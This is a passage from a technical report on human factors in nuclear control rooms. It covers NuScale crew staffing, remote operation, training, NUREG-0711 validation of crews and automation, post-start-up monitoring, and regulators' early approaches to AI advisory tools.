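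NuScale supported the proposal with a staffing test in a simulator. Its reports on the method and results date from December 2016, according to the NRC. The company aimed to show that six people could perform their tasks acceptably in difficult, high-workload conditions while keeping track of the plant and not becoming overloaded. The NRC accepted the crew of six and included an alternative staffing table in its proposed rule certifying the design, so an owner using the certified design would not need an exemption from 50.54(m).

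Automation was part of the justification. The NRC found that it helped keep workload manageable with 12 reactors. It also found that overview screens, which always show key information in the same place, helped operators stay aware of the plant. Its staff recognised that automation could create new kinds of error, and judged that NuScale had accounted for them.

According to the NRC, NuScale reviewed its early results and then studied a crew half that size, with a minimum of one operator and two senior operators for up to 12 modules. It ran new tests in a simulator of the 12-reactor control room, with test personnel acting as operators. The scenarios included accidents that the plant is designed to withstand, more severe accidents, and events that affected several modules. NuScale again measured performance, workload and situation awareness.

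NuScale submitted the plan in June 2020. NRC staff audited it in August and sent 15 questions in October. One question required NuScale to clarify how many reactors the staffing table covered and that the table counted people on site. Because people on site may be outside the control room, the table's notes also require a senior operator in the control room and a licensed operator at the controls whenever any reactor contains fuel.

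In May 2021, the NRC accepted the plan, with conditions, for use in licence applications. A future owner would still need an exemption to run the plant with three people. An owner using the certified design would need one from the six-person table in the proposed certification rule, and an owner using only a standard design approval would need one from 50.54(m).

#### Dropping the shift technical advisor

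The three-person plan also left out the shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew diagnose an accident. The NRC created this position after the Three Mile Island accident and required every plant to have an advisor on duty by 1 January 1980. It intended the position to last only until operators had better training and procedures. But in 1989 the Commission praised the advisor's independent assessment of accidents and supported keeping the role, and in 1993 its staff still saw a need for it.

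According to the NRC staff's summary for the commissioners, NuScale gave three reasons for doing without a shift technical advisor: better control room displays, less reliance on operator actions, and better-qualified shift managers and senior operators. These are good reasons to expect the crew to need less help, but they are a weaker answer to the Commission's point about independence. An advisor is most useful when the rest of the crew has settled on a wrong explanation, and a limited set of test scenarios may never produce that situation.

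An owner that runs the plant without an advisor needs another exemption, because NRC rules require a training programme for the position. As an alternative, the NRC's proposed Part 53 allowed a qualified person to give engineering advice from another location, possibly to several plants at once.

#### The later design and the long-term job

NuScale's later US460 design has six modules instead of 12. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the staffing plan as approved. Three people should find six reactors easier to run than 12, but the interface was unfinished when the NRC reviewed the design. The agency judged the process used to develop the interface sound and left it to later checks to confirm that operators could keep the plant safe. The final screens could still change how long each task takes.

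*Addressing work design in future operations of advanced nuclear reactors* (Reegård, Drøivoldsmo and Kwei-Narh, 2024) raises a different concern about small crews. The team at Halden and two process experts compared documents for a conventional plant with documents for a plant where three operators run up to 12 reactors. Operators in the second plant would have more information and more help from automation, but their work could be more mentally demanding, with periods of too much and too little to do. They would also have less variety in their work and less support from colleagues.

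No crews took part in this comparison, so it can't show that performance would suffer. It does identify a risk that a staffing test would probably miss, which is that three people may cope well with a hard scenario for an afternoon but become bored or worn out after several years. Reegård and colleagues plan simulator experiments, but acknowledge that these can measure only short-term performance and that studying the longer-term effects would require following operators in real jobs.

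### Running a reactor from somewhere else

The research by the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory behind RIL 2026-01, the letter on remote operation, also produced a paper by Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*. They define remote operation as command and control of a reactor from outside the site boundary, and compare four arrangements:

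- All control is on site, as at today's large plants.
- Control is on site, and people elsewhere monitor the data.
- Control is normally off site, but the site has a fully equipped control room and staff who can take over.
- Control is off site, and the site has only limited displays and controls, perhaps just enough to shut the reactor down.

Only the last two count as remote operation. The boundary is less clear in practice. Off-site engineers who only monitor the plant may start recommending actions, and a supervisor among them may tell the control room to raise power. Someone off site is then arguably helping to operate the reactor.

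**Lost communication** reduces the time available to act. In the level controller example, the earlier alarm gave the crew a margin of 154 seconds. If the connection fails just as the alarm should sound, and everything else goes as planned, the crew can tolerate an interruption of at most 154 seconds. The display must also make the interruption obvious, because a screen frozen at a level of 50% looks the same as the screen of a plant running normally. NUREG-0700 already has guidance on failed and degraded displays, based on NRC research into standards, experiments and actual failures of digital equipment.

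If the site has its own control room, the local crew can take over when the connection fails. Without one, the reactor may have to rely on automation and passive features until someone arrives. Morrow and Hughes Green want communication systems to support abnormal events and cyber disruptions as well as normal operation. This standard is hard to meet because the same fault could disable both the controller and the connection.

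When authority is divided between remote and local crews, each may wait for the other to act, or both may act at once. The crews therefore need a reliable way to establish and confirm who has control. They also need matching displays. If an open valve is green on one crew's screen and red on the other's, the crew taking over could misread the state of the plant.

The lack of physical cues affects how operators understand what is happening and anticipate what comes next, as well as how they detect faults. Cameras and additional sensors can replace some of what people on site see and hear. Hughes Green and colleagues suggest that remote operators may be aware of the plant in a different way, though not necessarily less aware, relying more on training and on their mental picture of the system. In the controller example, a remote operator could still compare flows and valve positions, but could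 not easily ask a colleague to listen to the pump.

**Wrong-unit errors** become possible whenever one person controls several reactors, whether nearby or in another state. With existing digital controls, an operator can adjust one component, forget to deselect it, and send the next command to it by mistake. With several reactors, the same slip could close a valve at a healthy plant while the faulty one continues to lose water. The NRC's general advice on selection errors, which is to require few selection steps and alert the operator to a step taken out of order, should help here too.

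Operators need displays that are consistent across reactors so that a skill learned on one works on another, but the displays must differ enough for operators to know which reactor they are viewing. A permanent label and a distinctive border may be enough in a quiet control room, but designers would need to test with crews whether operators still notice them when three reactors have alarms at the same time.

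Most of this analysis concerns hypothetical plants, and there is little nuclear experience to check it against. The research on workload comes from remote air traffic control and shipping, where operators responsible for several locations have had significant difficulties. Nuclear crews might do better because their plants have more automation, or worse because their procedures and training developed over decades of single-site operation.

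### What the industry expects people to do

*Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Agarwal, 2025) presents preliminary results from a survey of "stakeholders" in advanced reactors, who may include people other than developers. The survey was still open when Agarwal presented the results in September 2025. He does not give the sample size, but the percentages are consistent with 37 to 39 answers to each question.

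| Phase of operation | Extensive human action | Moderate | Limited or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Startup and shutdown | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Changing conditions | 5% | 46% | 49% |
| Abnormal conditions | 34% | 37% | 29% |

Most respondents expected people to do little during steady operation, but 71% expected moderate or extensive human action in abnormal conditions. Their plans therefore include the shift from low to high workload that worries human factors specialists. About half expected the human role to change as they deployed more reactors, so a crew size justified for the first plant may not suit later ones.

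Respondents ranked lower operating and maintenance costs as the biggest benefit of automation, with an average rank of 1.9 out of 4. Greater safety and greater efficiency tied for second at 2.56. They ranked the regulatory path as the biggest obstacle, followed by cybersecurity, cost, human factors, hardware and software. The average ranks for cost (3.55) and human factors (3.66) are too close to distinguish reliably with so few answers. The gap between regulation (2.32) and software (4.53) is much more convincing, and respondents saw getting approval for the automation as harder than building it.

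Only 34% of respondents thought autonomous control required AI, and 64% were uncomfortable with AI in a nuclear plant's control system.

The NRC is still working out parts of the regulatory path, which may become clearer with experience of Part 53. The agency's February 2026 slides, *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing*, list staffing tests, alternatives to the 50.54(m) minimums, and remote and autonomous operation among the new issues it expects to face.

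### Keeping manual skills that crews rarely use

Training has to supply the practice that operators of an automated plant do not get in their ordinary work. NRC rules require plants to use a "systems approach to training", in which trainers analyse the job, set objectives, design and deliver the training, test the trainees, and revise the programme according to how the trainees later perform at work.

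The last element is a problem for rare manual tasks. A plant may go ten years without a level controller failing, so daily operation won't show trainers whether crews can still control the level by hand. Trainers need simulator results instead, and they can use the task analysis to decide what to measure. They could simulate the failure without warning several months after training and check whether the crew still takes over within 170 seconds. If the crew now takes 300 seconds, it would take over just before the trip even with the earlier alarm, and it needs to practise more often.

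The scenario should require operators to notice the controller failure as well as operate the valve. Noticing the failure is the hardest part, and operators who know in advance that the controller will fail do not practise it. The trainers should also include the stuck sensor, because operators who have practised only with a working alarm may wait for one.

The NRC suggests using adaptive automation to let crews do more by hand during quiet periods, which can give them some practice on the real plant. This suits routine level control but not rare emergencies, because nobody would deliberately cause one in a working reactor. The owner must also accept some risk that a practising operator will trip the plant.

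Morrow and Hughes Green expect that some owners of advanced reactors will be new to nuclear power, and that developers or vendors may run central training programmes for them. A vendor with many identical reactors could collect far more evidence than a single plant on how quickly skills fade. But its instructors might not know that one site has an unreliable data connection, or that local staff need 20 minutes to reach the reactor, so the owner would still have to add those conditions to the training scenarios.

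## Testing crews and automation together, before and after start-up

Engineers may estimate from task analysis that an operator can take over from a failed controller in 170 seconds, but they can confirm this only in a trial with the finished screens, procedures and automation. This trial is part of Activity 10 of NUREG-0711, verification and validation. Engineers first check the design against written requirements (verification), then test whether crews can run the plant safely with it (validation).

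### The order of the checks

The NRC prefers applicants to work in this order:

1. **Task support verification.** The team compares the alarms, displays and controls with the needs listed in the task analysis. It records a discrepancy if something is missing, if a display lacks the necessary range or precision, or if the interface includes something that no task requires.
2. **Design verification.** The team compares the same equipment with human factors guidelines, such as NUREG-0700. An item passes only if every instance of it complies.
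3. **Integrated system validation.** Crews run realistic scenarios with the complete design.
4. **Resolution of discrepancies.** The team decides which faults to correct, corrects them and checks the result. It can do this after each of the other steps.

In the example of the water-level sensor that sticks at 50%, the team might find in the first check that no display compares the water entering the steam generator with the steam leaving it. In the second, it might find that the flow display shows an open valve in red when the rest of the room uses green. After the designers correct both faults, a crew could still miss the stuck sensor because a steady reading of 50% gives them no reason to look at the flows, and only the third check would reveal this problem.

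The NRC wants applicants to resolve the significant faults found in the first two checks before validation. If a crew fails a validation trial because a display is missing, evaluators learn little about the rest of the design.

A new control room can have thousands of displays and controls, so the team checks a sample. It selects operating conditions, turns them into scenarios, and verifies the equipment that crews need in those scenarios. This saves a lot of work, but all three checks can miss a display that matters only in a situation nobody selected.

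The NRC's method for the third check comes largely from a 1997 report, *Integrated System Validation*, by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues. The report sets out four conditions that would justify using simulator trials to make predictions about a real plant. The test has to represent the plant, its crews and its events, and the measures have to capture the performance that matters. The way the team runs the test must not distort the results, and the data must support the conclusion.

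### Writing scenarios in which automation fails

The NRC asks applicants to sample plant conditions, the crew's tasks, and circumstances that make mistakes more likely, such as fatigue or a sudden rise in workload. The sample should include every important human action and situations in which the crew must monitor automation that matters to risk. It should also include failures of sensors, automation, communications and displays.

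Some automation failures are much harder for the crew than others. The table gives three invented scenarios for a system that isolates a damaged steam generator by closing six valves.

| Failure | What happens | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | The system stops and sounds an alarm | Close the valves by hand |
| Partial | Five valves close and the sixth sticks half open, but the screen reports that the sequence is complete | Notice that steam is still flowing and stop it another way |
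| Silent | The radiation monitors fail, so the system never detects the ruptured tube | Work out what has happened from small changes in pressure and water level |

The third resembles an NRC example of a task that procedures don't fully cover. When the radiation monitors are out of action, operators can easily attribute the remaining symptoms to something else. A validation that included only the obvious failure would have much the same weakness that Wickens and colleagues found in the Halden experiment, in which the procedure system worked throughout.

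Each scenario needs a detailed script so that every crew faces the same problem. For the partial failure, the script would specify the reactor's starting power, when the valve sticks, how many operators are on shift and when the trial ends. It would also specify what the test staff say when they play people outside the control room. If the crew sends someone to look at the valve, that person should take a realistic time to get there and report only what a worker could see, so that the test staff don't diagnose the fault for the crew.

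The NRC also warns against relying too much on scenarios that are easy to run, familiar from textbooks or likely to end well. A project team under pressure has reasons to favour all three kinds.

### Choosing crews and a simulator

The participants should have a similar mix of age, experience and qualifications to the people who will run the plant. For an existing plant, they should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers. The NRC wants applicants to exclude members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen for their good performance. O'Hara and colleagues also advised against relying only on volunteers. A new type of reactor has no operators yet, so NuScale used test personnel in its staffing tests.

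Participants train until their performance stops improving. Otherwise, a poor result might reflect unfamiliarity with the screens. They don't practise the test scenarios, because knowing which fault to expect would inflate their results.

With only a few crews, the team should assign scenarios deliberately instead of at random. If a weak crew happened to get the easy scenarios and a strong crew the hard ones, both might pass a design that the weak crew couldn't use in a difficult accident. O'Hara and colleagues illustrate one solution with a Latin square, in which every crew runs every scenario and each scenario appears once in each position:

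| Position | Crew 1 | Crew 2 | Crew 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

This stops the hardest scenario from always coming last, when crews are tired but more practised. It doesn't balance what comes immediately before each scenario, since two of the three crews run B straight after A. If crews learn from A to distrust the valve display, B will look easier than it is.

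The simulator should reproduce the whole control room, including equipment that the scenarios don't require, because unneeded displays can distract people. Its model of the plant must be accurate, and information must arrive with the same delays as in the real control room. If the real screen updates three seconds late, a simulator without that delay gives the crew three extra seconds to stop a wrong command from the automation. The team should check the simulator against these requirements before the trials begin.

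Even an excellent simulator can't reproduce an ordinary night shift. Operators in a simulator know something is about to go wrong, so they watch more closely than they would after months of uneventful operation. They also don't have to weigh safety against lost electricity production. Validation in a simulator is therefore likely to underestimate complacency.

### Setting the pass mark beforehand

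The NRC expects the implementation plan to contain the scenarios, the measures and the criteria for judging them. It doesn't accept a plan that only promises to develop these later. If a team chose its time limit after seeing the results, it could pick one that every crew had met.

A team uses some measures to decide whether the design passes and others to help explain the result. The table shows how the team might measure the hypothetical partial failure.

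| Measure | Criterion | Basis for the criterion | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive steam released | Below the limit in the safety analysis | Engineering requirement | Pass or fail |
| Time to stop the flow through the sixth valve | 12 minutes | Engineering requirement | Pass or fail |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | No higher than in the existing control room | Comparison with an accepted system | Diagnosis |
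| Time spent looking for displays | Within the range found at earlier plants | Norm from many systems | Diagnosis |
| Understanding of the valve's position | Adequate in the opinion of process experts | Expert judgement | Diagnosis |

Skilled operators can keep the plant within its limits despite a bad interface, at least for a while. A crew might meet the 12-minute limit only because one operator ignored three other alarms to concentrate on the valve. Measures of workload and situation awareness could reveal how little capacity the crew had left.

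Measuring can also change what the crew does. If an evaluator pauses the trial to ask whether the sixth valve is closed, the crew will probably look at it. O'Hara and colleagues warn about questions that direct operators to information they would not otherwise have sought. The evaluator could instead ask about several valves, or wait until the scenario ends, though operators may then misremember what they knew.

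The evaluators can introduce bias too. The NRC wants no one on the validation team to have worked on the design, though members may belong to the same organisation. The team should first try out the procedure with people who won't be participants in the validation itself. Afterwards, someone who didn't do the original analysis should check it, including the favourable results. O'Hara and colleagues observe that people tend to recheck unfavourable results more carefully, so errors in the design's favour are more likely to go unnoticed.

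### How much a few successful crews can prove

Suppose that every crew passes. If each crew has the same probability *p* of success, and the crews are independent, the chance that all *n* of them succeed is *pⁿ*. The 95% lower bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which a perfect result would occur only one time in 20:

*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Crews, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate | Failure rate that the result can't rule out |
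|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 8 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 59 | 0.95 | 5% |

With a single failure among eight crews, the bound falls from 0.69 to about 0.53.

These figures assume that the crews are a random sample of everyone who will operate the plant, that the evaluators classify each result correctly, and that crews would do as well in the plant as in the simulator. The bound applies only to the scenario that the crews ran. If three crews each run ten different scenarios, the team has 30 results but only three independent crews for each scenario. Crews that trained together under the same instructor may share a misunderstanding, in which case there are effectively fewer than three independent crews.

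No plant employs anywhere near 59 crews, let alone the 300 or so needed to confirm a failure rate below 1%, and risk models often assume that operators are at least that reliable. Validation therefore can't confirm the failure probabilities in a risk model, but it can contradict them. If three of eight crews fail at an action that the model gives a failure probability of 0.01, that probability is almost certainly too low.

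O'Hara and colleagues thought validation teams were unlikely to be able to choose the number of crews by formal statistics. The trials have to cover so many conditions that they produce very little data on each. An average may also mean little, because two crews can control the same accident safely in different ways. The researchers left the number to judgement, and advised using more crews when performance varies widely between people or when the plant's safety depends heavily on what people do.

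The team therefore looks for several kinds of evidence that agree, including the margin by which crews beat the time limit. In the failed level controller example, the crew has 324 seconds between the early alarm and the reactor trip. Suppose three crews restore the level in 160, 175 and 190 seconds, and three others, using different screens, take 300, 310 and 320 seconds. Every crew succeeds in time, so both groups have the same lower bound of 0.37 on the probability of success. But the first group's average is about ten standard deviations inside the limit, and the second group's is only 1.4. Three times per group are too few to establish how crews vary, so the team should not turn these figures into a failure rate, but they are still a good reason to prefer the first set of screens.

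Results are also more credible when different measures agree. If operators report that they understood the plant, observers independently agree, and the simulator's records show that the operators checked the right valve, all three measures are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. If the operators say they understood but never checked the valve, the team has to find out why.

O'Hara and colleagues wanted teams to assume that performance is unacceptable until evidence shows otherwise. If a team started from the opposite assumption, a small and badly run test would favour the design, because it would be unlikely to prove that anything was wrong. Yet they also describe a successful validation as one that has failed to invalidate the design, which is hard to square with putting the burden of proof on the designers. That description is more realistic about what eight crews can establish, though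 the initial assumption of unacceptable performance is the better attitude for the people running the test.

### What happens when the tests find faults

A design can pass testing with operators and still have faults. When one utility replaced a turbine control system, trained operators tried the new system in test scenarios. The evaluators measured task performance, situation awareness and workload, watched for ways the new screens disrupted teamwork, and interviewed the operators. The crew clearly achieved its overall objectives and understood the situation well enough, and the new system was clearly better than the old one for warming the turbine and testing valves. The evaluators still found discrepancies, which they ranked by priority.

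This is reasonable evidence that operators could use the new system for the tasks in the scenarios. It is less rigorous than a test whose criteria are all set in advance, because the evaluators based their criteria partly on topics that came up in the interviews and observations. But this approach lets operators report problems that nobody thought to measure.

In NUREG-0711, the NRC sorts discrepancies by their consequences. The applicant must correct any that could reduce the margin of safety below an acceptable level, including any failure on a pass-or-fail measure. It should also correct those that could affect safety less severely, unless it can justify leaving them. The NRC also expects the applicant to address discrepancies that don't threaten safety but could have real consequences for the plant's output or the crew's efficiency.

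Delays from small faults can add up. An unclear label, a slow screen and a quiet alarm might each delay the crew by 20 seconds. Together they would take a minute, far more than the 10-second margin the crew had with the later level alarm. Several faults in one place can also be a sign of a wider problem, such as designers ignoring the style guide.

The team normally checks a correction with the same method that found the fault. If a display failed design verification, comparing the new version with the guidelines may be enough, but if crews failed a scenario, they may have to repeat it.

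Before changing the design, the team has to find out why the crews failed. The cause may be a real weakness, a peculiarity of the simulator or too little data. A team that blames the simulator should correct it and repeat the trial, because otherwise the team could blame the simulator for any unwelcome result.

### Whether validation comes too late

Integrated system validation takes place after the designers have finished the screens, procedures and training. If crews fail because the system closes six valves too quickly for them to follow, the designers should reconsider whether a single approval should close all six. O'Hara and colleagues wanted validation to confirm the division of work between people and automation, and they listed function allocation first among the possible causes of failure. But changing the allocation this late would also require another validation, and a project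 close to start-up has a strong incentive to add a warning to the procedure instead.

The usual reply is to test earlier. The NRC agrees, but NUREG-0711 classifies early trials as part of interface design and reserves "validation" for the test of the final design. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on control room verification and validation (IEC, 1995) goes further by listing verification and validation of the function assignment as separate activities, ahead of those for the integrated control room. Before anyone had designed the final screen, a team following that order could ask whether the crew should approve each valve movement.

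The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) developed a broader version of this idea after a 2015 workshop, recorded in NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications*. The experts there discussed how to reach "reasonable confidence" in a validation, and many favoured testing in stages. NEA's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) describes a series of coordinated tests, each with its own objectives, methods and results. Its example has four stages:

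| Stage | What a team might test for automatic isolation |
|---|---|
| Concept design | Whether operators can follow and interrupt the sequence on a simple mock-up |
| Subsystem design | Whether they notice a stuck valve on the working isolation screen |
| Integrated system | Whether a full crew copes with the rupture, the stuck valve and everything else at once |
| Deployment and operation | Whether crews still cope after years of use |

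The NEA describes three potential benefits of testing in stages: designers can find problems while they are cheaper to correct, the tests can cover more scenarios in total, and evaluators can improve their methods before the final test. It presents these benefits as potential because the method was still new and the standards did not formally define it.

An early draft of the report included two earlier stages, one for planning and analysis and one for specifying requirements. Some expert reviewers doubted that tests at those stages would be worthwhile or apply to the final design, so the example no longer includes them. Designers often make their first allocation decisions during those stages. Multi-stage validation therefore only partly answers the criticism, because it can show that an allocation is bad before the screens are finished, but usually after someone has chosen it.

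The experts also doubted that a team could pool data from different stages, and the authors agreed that it should combine the conclusions instead. For example, if three crews succeed with a mock-up, five with a subsystem and eight with the final design, the lower bound should be 0.69, based on the last eight crews. Counting all 16 successes would raise it to 0.83, but the first eight crews used something different from the final design. Their success only makes it more plausible that the concept is sound.

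Staged testing also uses up participants. The NRC advises against reusing participants from earlier evaluations in the final test, and a plant with six crews can't provide new participants for every stage. The owner could borrow operators from a similar plant, or accept some repeat participants and disclose this. I would rather see a few repeat participants in the final test than no early test, if the scenarios are new to them.

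In 2022 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents nuclear companies, told the NRC that its members were also concerned about the lack of precedent and clear acceptance criteria for multi-stage validation. An owner that doesn't know what counts as passing an early stage can't easily plan a project around it. In *Formative Evaluation for Optimal Upgrades in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, Boring found the same gap in control room modernisation, where no standard process defined satisfactory performance with an early design, and proposed a framework that other utilities could use as a template. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* suggests that early, repeated evaluations can form the basis of a safety case, a structured argument in which each claim about safety rests on stated evidence. This would give early tests a recognised purpose in licensing, but a regulator would still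 have to decide how much each one proves.

#### Limerick

The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania is a recent example of early testing for an upgrade that adds automation. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) describes a single digital platform that replaces the logic and control of the existing safety systems. The project also adds "automated operator aids", which automate various safety system operations.

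The owner applied for approval in September 2022. A preliminary validation took place in Idaho National Laboratory's simulator during the week of 20 February 2023, according to the laboratory's *Limerick Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Upgrade Human Factors Engineering Preliminary Validation Report*. The approval, which covers use of the operator aids from the main control room, came on 2 January 2026, according to the NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026).

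The preliminary test therefore came almost three years before approval, which left far more time to change the design than a test just before start-up would have. But even from a test that early, a team could learn little about whether the work should be allocated to an operator if every scenario takes the operator aids as given and the evaluators look only at the screens.

### Checking the plant that was built

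The finished control room may differ from the one tested. Builders may install a screen in a different position, programmers may correct a fault after the last trial, and an individual plant may need displays that the standard design lacked. In activity 11, the applicant compares the actual interface, procedures and training with those that passed, and corrects or justifies any differences. The applicant also has to test features that the earlier checks did not cover, close the remaining human factors issues and explain how it dealt with each important human action.

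Equipment has to be tested separately from the crew. At Limerick, a new licence condition requires the owner to finish seismic, environmental and electromagnetic testing of critical components before Unit 1 starts up with the new system. Passing those tests would show that the hardware can survive an earthquake, for example, but not that the crew understands what the automation does afterwards.

An owner may upgrade a working plant over several outages, so crews may spend a whole fuel cycle with a mixture of old and new controls. They might begin an isolation on a touchscreen and finish it with a switch across the room. The NRC wants the owner to analyse tasks, write procedures and train crews for each interim arrangement, and to validate the arrangement if the affected tasks are important enough to risk. New screens that are installed but not yet working should be clearly marked, because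 someone may try to use them.

### Monitoring crews after start-up

Activity 12 begins when workers first load fuel and continues for the life of the plant. The NRC wants evidence that crews can still perform important actions within the time and performance criteria, and that changes to the plant haven't made those actions harder. It doesn't expect owners to repeat the full validation periodically. Owners can gather much of the evidence during regular simulator training, and they should monitor the most important actions most closely.

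Trends can reveal a problem before any crew fails. Suppose that crews take an average of 170 seconds to recover from the failed level controller in the first year, 200 in the second and 230 in the third. Every crew beats the 324-second limit, so an owner who recorded only passes and failures would see nothing wrong. But if the trend continued, the average crew would run out of time in a little over three more years.

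For tasks that crews rarely perform by hand, these trends have to come from the simulator. Owners can't observe crews in a real design-basis accident, so the NRC tells them to use the closest available evidence. Monitoring therefore shares some of validation's weaknesses. Operators still know they are in a simulator, and they may have learned which faults their instructors like to use.

When performance declines, the owner has to find the cause and prevent a recurrence. A single crew that recovers slowly may need more practice, but if every crew is slow, the cause could be a new screen or procedure, and extra training would only hide the fault.

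### When a change calls for new tests

The NRC expects reviewers to look for a new integrated validation if a modification changes what people do, makes their tasks more demanding, or affects displays and procedures in a way that could worsen performance. A minor change with little effect on workload or the chance of error may not need one. The scenarios in the new validation can focus on the affected tasks, including those whose screens look the same as before.

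The size of an engineering change is a poor guide to whether it needs a new trial. Replacing every label in the control room with a clearer one of the same wording might need only design verification. But if a programmer removes the pauses between valve movements in the isolation sequence, the operator can no longer stop a wrong isolation after the first valve. That small software change needs a new trial because it removes a human check, even though the screen, the procedure and the final valve positions stay the same. The decision whether to run a new trial comes up much more often when software keeps changing after approval.

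Owners also need to assess the combined effect of changes. The NRC warns that many small modifications can leave a control room with inconsistent screens and several ways to do the same thing. If an owner judges each modification separately, none may seem to justify a new validation, even though the control room eventually differs substantially from the one that passed.

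## Applying the process to AI systems

An AI system learns a task from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Its supplier may replace it with a new version every few months, and operators can't trace its reasoning through a logic diagram, as they can with an automatic reactor trip. Engineers developed the twelve activities of NUREG-0711 for equipment that reviewers can inspect and that stays the same between modifications. Nuclear plants have mostly avoided this mismatch so far because they use AI mainly for paperwork.

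### What plants use AI for

Nearly all 94 US reactors could adopt AI tools in 2026, and most did, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Plants use the tools, which are based on large language models, to search their records, prepare government filings and look up past solutions to similar problems. One supplier, Nuclearn, says it has more than 65 US partners. Another product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), became available across the North American fleet in August. Its maker, Atomic Canyon (2026), says that NIVA cites source records in its answers and searches reports of past events by meaning as well as by keyword. Three industry bodies helped develop and validate it, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). IEEE Spectrum stressed that people oversee the Nuclearn and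 NIVA models and that the models have no role in plant operations.

Some planned tools would come closer. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant and aimed to pilot it by the end of 2026. Nuclearn (2026) is working with GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators, on software that lets instructors write scenarios in ordinary language and summarises how trainees performed. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to build "AI-assisted operator decision support". Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* reported in April 2025 that a research tool called PRO-AID already diagnoses plant faults in real time and explains them to staff, but that no commercial nuclear plant was using it.

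In China, developers have announced AI for control as well as advice. Nuclear Engineering International reports that China General Nuclear's Hualong One 2.0 reactor has a control system with AI models that reduces daily manual operations by 30%. Ordinary automation may account for much of that reduction. ADANES is a proposed energy system whose reactor needs a particle accelerator to keep the nuclear reaction going. The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) describes five layers of AI for ADANES, including one that controls the physical system. This layer is still a plan, as the facility that will test the reactor concept is still being built.

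*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden programme, defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, including what the operators do. Software that an engineer uses at a desk to search old reports is outside the loop, and the engineer usually has time to notice a mistake. The same software is inside the loop if it advises the crew during an upset. A troubleshooting assistant could therefore enter the control loop without any change to its code if a shift manager consulted it while alarms were sounding. Plants need rules about who may use such a tool and when, as well as an assessment of the tool itself.

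### What regulators have said

In June 2023 the NRC began studying whether its rules could accommodate AI. Its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply, and the NRC published the report in October 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the researchers found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The largest category covered periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides tend to be written on the assumption that a person does the work. In the category for training and human factors, the researchers were unsure whether operators should still train on functions that AI performs, and whether an AI system needs a switch for handing control to the crew.

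The NRC describes its framework as generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that need clarification. This is a reasonable description of what the rules permit, since most of them require an action to be completed without specifying that a person must do it. But it doesn't explain how a reviewer should decide whether a particular AI system is good enough. A year after the study, Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, acknowledged that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers have difficulty judging whether an application is complete. The NRC working group wanted each technical area to choose its own form of guidance, such as a desk guide for inspectors. Its least preferred options were to write new regulations, revise the guides one by one, rely on consensus standards or change nothing.

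The NRC's newer pages use "super intelligence" or "SI" where older ones use "artificial intelligence". The agency explains on its page *Super Intelligence* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 changed the term, and that both terms refer to the same technologies.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). These are neither requirements nor formal guidance. The regulators classify AI systems by how much a failure would affect safety and how autonomous the AI is. When a failure could seriously affect safety, they also distinguish between systems that leave enough time for someone to verify the output before acting on it and systems that don't.

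They also warn that an AI system with no obvious safety role can still affect safety. In their example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor more often and puts unnecessary demands on its protection systems.

In 2025, the IAEA issued guidance on deploying AI. According to *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), the guidance covers human factors and explainability and recommends stricter treatment where the risk is higher. Slides from 2023 on the NRC's website describe a plan for the guidance to consider a system's autonomy and safety significance and to focus on how to verify and validate the system. The NRC is working with French and German organisations on methods for using language software in nuclear oversight, for example to classify event reports.

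### An adviser that ranks diagnoses

The three regulators give the example of an AI adviser in a control room. No standard specifically covers such a system, so they would expect the plant's owner to collect the relevant standards on control rooms, software and safety classification, identify what they don't cover, and manage the remaining risk with other measures.

In a more detailed, invented version, a tube has ruptured in steam generator B while the radiation monitors on the steam lines are out of order. The adviser reads the plant's data and displays three possible causes:

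1. A small coolant leak inside the containment building (70%)
2. A faulty pressure instrument (20%)
3. A ruptured tube in generator B (10%)

An AI adviser that can't operate any equipment explains that a tube rupture is unlikely because radiation in the steam lines is normal. The display shows a normal reading only because the monitors have failed. The adviser learned from simulated accidents in which the monitors nearly always worked.

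### Deciding what the adviser is for

A comparison of what people and AI systems can do may be out of date within months. Suppose the first version of the adviser identifies the right cause in 80% of test cases and the second in 95%. The owner might then consider letting the second version select the emergency procedure, even though it could still fail in some cases that the first handled correctly. An allocation of functions justified by test results therefore applies only to the version tested.

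Basing the allocation of tasks on what the crew can check is more durable. If the adviser proposes causes and the crew confirms one from the instruments before acting, that division still makes sense when the software improves. It also fits Dickerson's view that more capable automation doesn't change the logic of dividing tasks.

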